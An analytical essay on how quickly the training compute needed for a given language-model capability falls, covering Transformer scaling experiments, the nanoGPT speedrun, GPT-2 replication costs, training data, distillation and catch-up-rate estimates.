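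The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP goes about a million times beyond them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the degree of scale dependence may itself change with scale. In the revised paper's sensitivity test, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the gain for 2012 to 2023 from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Spread over 11 years, though, the range is only about 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

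Earlier studies also provide a partial check on the fitted curves. The curves imply a 77-fold saving at the compute scale of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold savings, so the curves may overstate the saving somewhat. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Released models cannot show whether the curves are accurate, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that there are too few data to test scale dependence in detail.

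The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range they covered. They are weak evidence about its size at the frontier, and little evidence about whether the next improvement will behave the same way. One current method that might is the mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving from this, but Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the amount, but both find that the saving grows with compute.

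### The cost of matching GPT-2

A replication gives a more direct measure of what a latecomer pays. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes using nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models, to train a model that outscored OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of 22 benchmarks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. Karpathy's training run in January 2026 took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73, at about $24 an hour for all eight.

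The cost fell about 590-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware, fewer operations and fuller use of the chips all contributed. The project's Mintlify documentation gives 4.33 × 10^19 operations for the new run. The number for GPT-2 is less certain, because OpenAI never said how many times the model went through its training text. Gundlach cites Karpathy's estimate of 100 billion tokens in total, which for a model with 1.5 billion parameters means 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion, or 9 × 10^20 operations.

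| | GPT-2 (2019) | nanochat (January 2026) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21-fold |
| Price of 10^18 operations at the chips' peak speed | $5.29 | $0.84 | 6.3-fold |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 11% | 50% | 4.5-fold |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590-fold |

Hardware thus accounts for a factor of about six, or 1.3-fold a year. Gundlach puts it at 11, but that figure uses a peak H100 speed that applies only to sparse or lower-precision calculations, and this run used neither. The saving in operations and the improvement in chip use multiply to 94, or 1.9-fold a year. If GPT-2 went through its text 20 times, as some estimates suggest, the saving in operations would be about 44-fold and the improvement in chip use about twofold, but their product would be the same.

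The catch-up rate here is 2.5 when measured in money but only about 1.5 to 1.7 when measured in operations. A follower short of money benefits from the whole fall in cost, but one that cannot buy newer chips misses the gain from better hardware. Gains from using chips more fully can't continue for long, because no chip can run above 100% of its peak speed.

Both ends of the comparison are a little arbitrary. OpenAI had no reason to minimise the cost of GPT-2, so some of the saving comes from avoiding waste, such as repeating the same text many times. Karpathy thought much cheaper runs were possible. By 14 March 2026 the record had fallen to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a service that summarises software projects. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, which raises the yearly factor to 2.7.

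### The nanoGPT speed competition

The replication of GPT-2 changed the data, the chips and the methods together. The nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, holds more of these fixed. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with about 124 million parameters on a fixed body of web text, and try to reach a target loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Gundlach estimates that almost all of the speed-up came from needing fewer operations, and that running them faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

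Gundlach spreads the 31-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size. The gain was made in 22 months, a rate of more than sixfold a year, but the starting point was roughly GPT-2's design from 2019, and the first 20 records came mostly from adding methods that researchers had developed since then. According to METR, Parker Whitfill found a similar rate to Gundlach's in a separate analysis.

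This is close to the 1.58-fold a year from the LSTM experiments at 10^18 FLOP, but the agreement is partly coincidental, because the earlier figure includes the gain from switching to Transformers, which the competition's figure excludes. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the competition implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contestants' tricks work only at this scale or on this task, and that the experiments missed some real improvements.

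Contestants got similar gains in models with 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters, if anything slightly larger in the small models. So the competition shows no strong dependence on model size, at least over this narrow range. Karpathy found that many but not all ideas from small models carried over to larger ones, and that settings tuned on small models needed checking at the target size.

The follower in the earlier example has a tenth of the leader's compute. With a gain of 1.6-fold a year, it would take about 13 months to catch up if both sides' compute kept growing, and nearly five years if its own compute stayed flat.

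The competition also shows that copying an improvement can be much cheaper than finding one. METR classified the records by where each idea came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted methods 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. By July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Anyone can copy the published code and repeat the record run for less than a dollar in chip time. Leading companies don't publish their code like this, so companies that follow them save less by copying.

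Small-scale work can also produce ideas that matter at the frontier, so at least some important methods can be discovered without a leader's compute. One early record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Moonshot later used Muon in Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it in GLM-4.5.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, and the speedrun's rules keep it fixed, but better data may have saved more compute than better methods. Byrnes guesses that better data made matching GPT-2 about eight times cheaper. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat used pages selected for their educational value, which probably prepare a model better for tests of knowledge and reasoning. In March 2026, switching to another dataset helped cut nanochat's record training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

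Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the effect of data in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models on different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold.

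Multiplying those figures gives a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han compared the oldest design and dataset directly with the newest, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The savings seem to overlap, as they did for the components of the Transformer. Gundlach's rougher estimate, which adds the effect of better data to the speedrun's gains, is about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the follower with flat compute would need about three years.

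Better data may help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that poor text takes up capacity a small model needs, while a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If so, better data saves less compute at larger scales, and a follower trying to match a very large model would gain less from it than these experiments suggest.

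Patel and Han compared only public collections of web text. Leading companies also pay experts to write training material and use existing models to generate it, and nobody outside those companies has run a comparable experiment to measure how much compute this saves.

### Post-training and the largest models

All these experiments concern pre-training, but many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which came after the period they studied, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

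Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner than large ones. But no one has measured how much compute reinforcement learning saves at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. That experiment would be harder to design because the result also depends on the data and on every earlier stage of training.

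The experiments also use far less compute than today's largest training runs, which Forethought puts at about 10^26 FLOP, more than two million times the compute of Karpathy's GPT-2 replication. At that size, training can become unstable, and chips can run short of memory or spend too long exchanging data. Patel and Han argue that many newer designs were valuable mainly because they removed such obstacles, which let developers use more compute. A small experiment would show almost no compute saving from such a method, even if a follower could not train a frontier-sized model without it.

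## Experiments on training a model from a stronger model's outputs

Leaders and followers can both use the training methods compared so far, but only a follower can learn from a model stronger than its own, which is called distillation. Distillation is therefore the most likely source of a large m, the term for the follower's own saving in the delay formula. Estimates of the saving range from about twofold to more than a hundredfold, depending on which abilities the student model must match and which compute the researchers count.

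### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In ordinary pre-training, the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability, q(x), to the token x that actually comes next in the text. The loss at that position is

−log q(x)

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's, the loss becomes

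−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor prescribed", and the teacher gives 50% to "antibiotics", 30% to "painkillers" and 20% to "rest". The text contains only one of these continuations. Without a teacher, the student would have to process many similar sentences to learn the proportions. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list several competing explanations of why this helps, one of which is that it makes the learning process less noisy.

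Outside followers can rarely do this with a leading closed model. They get only the text it generates, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, so they usually train on written answers instead. The follower collects questions, has the teacher answer each one (often several times), discards answers that are wrong or unreadable, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token with the ordinary loss. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now call this distillation too, although the word once referred only to matching probabilities.

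In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead of the teacher. The teacher then calculates the probability of each token, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities, but anyone can calculate those for an open-weight model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, suggests that open-weight models may be easier to distil from, and that the best are now strong enough that developers can do without closed ones.

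### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early results from training on a stronger model's written answers were discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate closed ones such as ChatGPT. These models picked up the style and followed instructions better, and human raters had trouble seeing how they differed from the originals. But they improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a strong base model, but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily copy the persona and behaviour of the company's finished model.

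*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a much more successful attempt, using a teacher that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek's researchers assembled 804,745 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About 49% were on mathematics, 26% on code and 22% on general tasks such as writing, while science and logic made up just over 1% each. For the reasoning problems, the researchers sampled several answers from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. They then trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on two or three passes through this text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

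The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly on the first attempt. AIME is a competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
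| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead of distillation | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests. Training on written answers can therefore transfer problem-solving ability as well as style, contrary to what the 2023 results suggested. DeepSeek's examples contained long worked solutions, mostly with checked answers, and its students started from newer base models. The experiments do not separate the effects of these differences. But they do support the older paper's point that the base model matters. After training on the same examples, the largest Qwen student scored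 72.6% on AIME and the smallest scored 28.9%.

Training the 32-billion-parameter student cost only an estimated $4,000 to $6,000, assuming H800 chips running at 25% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each. This is based on the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 operations. DeepSeek used another 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, to create the examples. These figures exclude the pre-training of the student's base model and everything DeepSeek spent on building the teacher.

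DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The resulting model did worse than the distilled version on every test. Each step used 512 answers, for a total of more than five million. The distilled model trained on 1.6 to 2.4 million, counting repeats. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter per token: two to write the answer, two to compare it with a reference model and six to learn from it. If the answers were equally long on average, reinforcement learning took at least 3.5 to 5 times as much compute as distillation.

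### Why the saving looks larger on MATH than on GPQA

In the Epoch AI essay on developers with less compute, Ho uses these students to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves at a given score. The estimated saving is several-fold on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. According to a note in the essay, the students had access to R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) both describe training on text alone. An outsider who could collect the same answers could therefore have saved as much compute.

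The training examples explain part of the difference, because the students had about 395,000 in mathematics and only 10,000 in science. The two smallest Qwen students also started from versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students started from general models. Some of the apparent saving from distillation on MATH therefore comes from that earlier training. The 14-billion-parameter student scores only about one point higher than the 7-billion-parameter one on MATH, but ten points higher on GPQA.

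A small model can make up for some of its weakness in mathematics by working through a problem slowly and checking the result. On GPQA it also has to know the science, and a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

MATH is also too easy a test to separate the stronger models. The 7-billion-parameter student is less than five points behind its teacher on MATH, but 24 points behind on AIME, another mathematics test. A developer that looked only at MATH could conclude that the student had nearly caught up.

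GPT-4o and similar models do not reason at length before they answer, so comparing the students with them measures the benefits of reasoning and distillation together. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher reached 91.6% on MATH. Compared with that model, distillation adds only 2.7 points on MATH, but 7.1 on GPQA and 25.6 on AIME. Much of the saving that distillation appears to give on MATH therefore comes from reasoning, which a follower with enough compute could also get from reinforcement learning.

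Some of the students' success may come from test questions in the training data. DeepSeek removed passages that matched the tests, but it warns that this method misses paraphrased questions and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected.

### Distillation scaling laws

The R1 experiments used one teacher and six students. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, varied both sides systematically. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and gave the students the teachers' full probabilities. They then fitted a formula for the loss S that a student reaches:

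S = T + T^(−c₀) × [1 + (T ÷ (d₁ × U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. U is the loss the same student would reach on that many tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%, including those of models stronger than the ones used to fit it.

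The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and data would reach the teacher's loss. The part of the formula between T and that bracket grows as the teacher improves, because a stronger teacher is harder to imitate. At first the fall in T outweighs this growth, but beyond some point it no longer does, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a larger one with the same loss.

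Busbridge and colleagues also count the compute. With the usual approximations, the total is

6 × N × D (training the student)
+ 2 × M × D (calculating the teacher's probabilities)
+ 6 × M × E (training the teacher)

where M is the teacher's number of parameters and E is the number of tokens it trained on. Take a student with 10 billion parameters that trains on one trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters that trained on ten trillion.

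| Cost | Operations | Who pays, if the teacher is a leader's open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.06 × 10^24 | Follower |
| Calculating the teacher's probabilities | 0.20 × 10^24 | Follower |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^24 | Leader |

The follower uses 0.26 × 10^24 operations, about a twenty-fourth of the total. Distillation should be compared with ordinary training of the small model, not with that total, because the follower would never have trained the large teacher just to make a small model. With the same number of operations, it could have trained the 10-billion-parameter model on 4.3 trillion tokens without a teacher. Distillation is worthwhile only if the student learns more from one trillion tokens with the teacher's probabilities than from 4.3 trillion without them.

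Busbridge and colleagues find that if the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is always better.

So the follower saves compute only because the leader has already trained the teacher model. The saving also shrinks as the follower's own compute budget grows, which is another reason to expect m to fall as the follower approaches the leader.

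Leaders can also spread the compute used to train a teacher over several models, by using the teacher to make their own smaller ones. According to Hugging Face, most frontier laboratories now also train separate expert models by reinforcement learning and distil them into one, because it is hard to make a single model good at everything. Distillation is therefore useful to leaders even when no outside model is stronger than theirs.

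*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) measures the compute needed to train student models when the teacher already exists. The researchers used an open model with 8 billion parameters to train students with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion, and calculated the teacher's probabilities once for all three. The 1.5-billion-parameter student took about a seventh of the compute of SmolLM2 and about half that of EuroLLM, two models of similar size trained without this teacher. Overall, the paper reports that the students needed 2 to 10 times less compute for competitive performance. The models also differ in their data and design, so distillation may not account for all of the difference.

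This evidence applies most directly to followers that can use an open-weight model as the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the scaling laws cover pre-training on existing text, whereas in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns. The laws also do not give the compute saved by training on a teacher's written answers, which contain much less information per token than its full output probabilities.

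### The size of the saving

Ho bases the estimate of a several-fold saving in compute on broader comparisons than those on MATH and GPQA. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Token and parameter counts don't convert directly into compute, and Ho calls the evidence patchy.

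Larger reported savings usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. An earlier Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Training both models took 3% more compute than training the teacher alone. The 3% figure applies to a follower that doesn't have to train the teacher, but only for a narrow set of language tasks.

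Recent experiments have found that distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for post-training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 chip-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. The distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, and a student can skip the search because its teacher has already found them.

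A tenfold saving in post-training is a much smaller saving overall if pre-training still costs the same. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of the training compute, and distillation makes that part ten times cheaper, the total saving is

m = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/10)

The table applies this to the follower in the earlier example, which has a tenth of the leader's compute and would catch up in ten months without distillation.

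| Share of compute that goes on reinforcement learning | Saving on the whole training run | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 8 |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 3 |

Ho's several-fold saving is therefore plausible for a model trained mostly with reinforcement learning. To save as much on a model that depends mainly on pre-training, the follower would have to reduce pre-training compute too. The tenfold figure also comes from on-policy distillation, which a follower normally cannot do with a closed teacher model.

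The saving soon stops growing as examples are added. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) increased the number of examples from 16,500 to 88,900. The average score of one student, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. A second student, which was better at the start, gained 2.7 points in all. Replacing the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash added just 0.4 points. Anthropic alleges that some followers have collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but for students of this size, a follower would soon gain little by collecting more answers of the same kind.

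A stronger teacher does not always help either. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. R1 often did poorly at teaching a 3-billion-parameter model. Teachers from an unfamiliar model family also tended to give worse results, perhaps because their reasoning was harder for the student to learn from.

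*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a more regular pattern when teacher and student belonged to the same family. The student's error rate was nearly proportional to the teacher's, so halving the teacher's errors would nearly halve the student's. Larger students had proportionally fewer errors, and between two teachers with the same score, the smaller one taught better. A leader distilling its own models benefits from this regularity, but an outsider learning from a closed model usually has only text from a teacher of a different family and should expect less predictable results.

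### Breadth, long tasks and trial and error

A small student model can do well on the tasks its teacher demonstrates but lack the teacher's range of abilities. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match that range, and notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. DeepSeek's own examples were almost all single exchanges, which the company says may limit R1's ability to hold longer conversations.

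Narrow training need not damage the abilities a student model already has. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) tested three small models on general benchmarks before and after distillation for agent tasks. Their average scores rose slightly, although Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.7% to 71.3%.

Skills can also carry over to related tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained on only 2,322 examples of a teacher using websites completed 41.5% of tasks on the WebArena benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model improved on all five benchmarks tested, including a gain of 18.2 points on one that used business software it had not seen in training. Smaller students gained less on WebArena, with 11.1 points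 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.1 for a 2-billion-parameter one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an old model by then, so this is better evidence that a follower can reach a past level with little compute than that it can match current leaders. The small web agents in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* reached only about half of their teacher's success rate.

Long tasks are difficult for a student model that has only copied answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation transfers what the teacher does but not how it recovers from mistakes. A student that makes an error its teacher would not have made may reach a situation that none of its examples covered, and then make more errors. This is more likely to happen in a task with hundreds of steps than in a short exam. The paper did not test this argument, but it would explain why a follower's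 model can come closer to the leader's on exams than in its work as an agent.

Student models may also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when long reasoning is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled models wrote about 2.4 times as much as their base models across tasks, however hard the problem was. A follower that saved compute in training would then need more compute to serve each user.

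Reinforcement learning addresses some of these problems because the model practises on its own attempts. DeepSeek's researchers expected that adding it would substantially improve their student models. But a follower has to use its own compute for this, and it needs a good enough model to start from. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on earlier models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the models did not improve meaningfully on AIME.

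On-policy distillation provides similar practice, but *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that each training step takes slightly more compute than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the teacher is usually larger than the reference model it replaces. In the paper's experiments, however, a combination of the two methods soon took less time per step, because the student learned to write shorter answers. The follower still needs chips to generate the student's attempts, run the teacher and update the student.

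The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that people have therefore overestimated how much Chinese developers depend on leading models. Millidge accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a follower a very good start in reasoning, but thinks that losing them would not slow these developers massively. The experiments support the first point better than the second, because they measure how much a teacher helps at one stage of training, and none removed the teacher from a follower's whole development programme.

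## Estimates of how fast the compute for a known capability falls

Experiments can measure how much compute a single change saves, such as a new design or a stronger teacher. But developers make many changes at once, so researchers estimate the combined effect by comparing how much training compute older and newer released models needed to reach the same score. Central estimates of the reduction in compute range from threefold to about 60-fold a year, whereas the controlled pre-training experiments pointed to roughly 1.6- to 2.2-fold.

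### Why catching up can get cheaper faster than the frontier advances

To measure the catch-up rate, a researcher needs to know when each model came out, how well it scored and how much compute its developer used. The frontier efficiency gain is harder to measure, because it depends on how well, for example, the methods of 2023 would work with the compute of 2026. Nobody trains a model that way, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

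The catch-up rate can be much higher than the rate at which leaders become more efficient, because it includes what followers save through distillation. Suppose a leader reaches a capability with 10^25 operations, and a follower then matches it with 10^24 by training on the leader's answers. The compute needed for that capability has fallen tenfold, but the leader can do no more with its next 10^25 operations than it could before.

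The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that naively compounding this one-month difference would imply a 5^12-fold improvement a year, or about 240 million-fold. A follower could match Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute, but most of that saving probably came from a difference between the two companies, and it won't recur every month.

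The frontier gain could also be the larger one if additional compute brought rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier. Matching the effect of a better method with compute alone would then take an enormous amount.

### Fitting a formula to compute, capability and time

One way to estimate the rate is to fit a formula that separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size and amount of training text. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The 95% interval, recalculated later with updated data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate does not cover post-training, which has since become much more important.

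Parker Whitfill, who has also studied the nanoGPT competition, objects that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any one time. It would underestimate progress if the companies with the most compute also had the best methods, because it would count some of the gains from methods as gains from compute, and it would overestimate progress if those companies were unusually wasteful. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho called the objection potentially devastating and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. On an exponential trend, that would mean progress of about 1.13-fold a year instead of threefold.

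*A Rosetta Stone*, which Ho wrote with colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with part of this problem. The researchers first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes from the same family, which Meta had trained with the same methods and data. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

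exp(Δb ÷ k)

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the capability frontier, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data account for a little over half of the progress at the frontier. Achieving the rest would require about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold growth assumed in the earlier delay calculations.

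The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

If more compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress, so a small k gives a high rate. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Allowing for all three families, they put the yearly fall between 1-fold (no fall) and 50-fold. Each family has only four models, and all of them come from one company, whose k may not apply to others.

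Other choices change the estimate about as much. When the researchers estimated k from all models at once, the yearly fall was 2.7-fold. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes the gains from both to compute. When they added the release date to the regression, the fall was 20-fold. Statistics alone can't reliably separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

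The sixfold estimate covers frontier models and excludes distilled ones, so it is closer to a frontier efficiency gain than to a catch-up rate. The researchers found a ninefold fall among models that used the best methods for their date, regardless of capability.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

A simpler method requires no formula for how compute produces capability. The researcher picks a score, finds the first model to reach it, then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall.

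In *A Rosetta Stone*, this method gave a median fall of about tenfold a year, with individual levels ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The paper describes the method as less reliable than its formula and puts it in an appendix. Aaron Scher made it the main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. The table shows the results for seven levels.

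| Index score to reach | Period | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 6 | 11-fold |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |

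The median rate across all the levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Using only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident lowered these figures to 13-fold and 47-fold. Scher had previously believed the rate was threefold. Based on these results and earlier research, Scher settled on 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

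The line for a score of 20 is probably the most informative. It has the most record-setters, covers 28 months, and begins with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and was probably the first model to pass 20. The compute needed fell 8.6-fold per year, or about 150-fold over the whole period. The 30,000-fold figure comes from seven months of data and cannot describe a lasting trend.

### Two Qwen models compared

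Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. To the usual six operations per parameter per token, Scher added 10% for post-training:

1.1 × 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion = 8.6 × 10^24 operations

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for each token. By the same method, its training took 7.8 × 10^23 operations, an elevenfold reduction. At 57-fold a year, a reduction of that size would take

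12 × ln 11 ÷ ln 57 = 7.1 months

An elevenfold reduction in compute would take about 10 months at a rate of 16-fold a year, and more than two years at threefold a year. The newer model scored higher than the older one, so its developer had reduced the compute needed for the older model's score by a factor of at least 11 in seven and a half months, a rate of about 47-fold a year.

Scher also compared the two base models, before post-training, and found them very close in capability, so most of the reduction in compute seems to come from pre-training, where the newer model had a more efficient design and different data. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which might explain its better scores. Alibaba used distillation in developing the Qwen3 family, and this calculation doesn't include the compute for training the teacher models.

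The newer model used about 60 million tokens to answer the index's questions, and the older one used about 8.5 million. Scher estimated the cost at about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. But the newer model uses so few parameters per token that it probably needed fewer operations for its answers, perhaps a third as many if we ignore the extra work of handling long texts. The older model was cheaper for customers because it used fewer tokens and providers charged about as much per token for the newer model, despite its smaller size.

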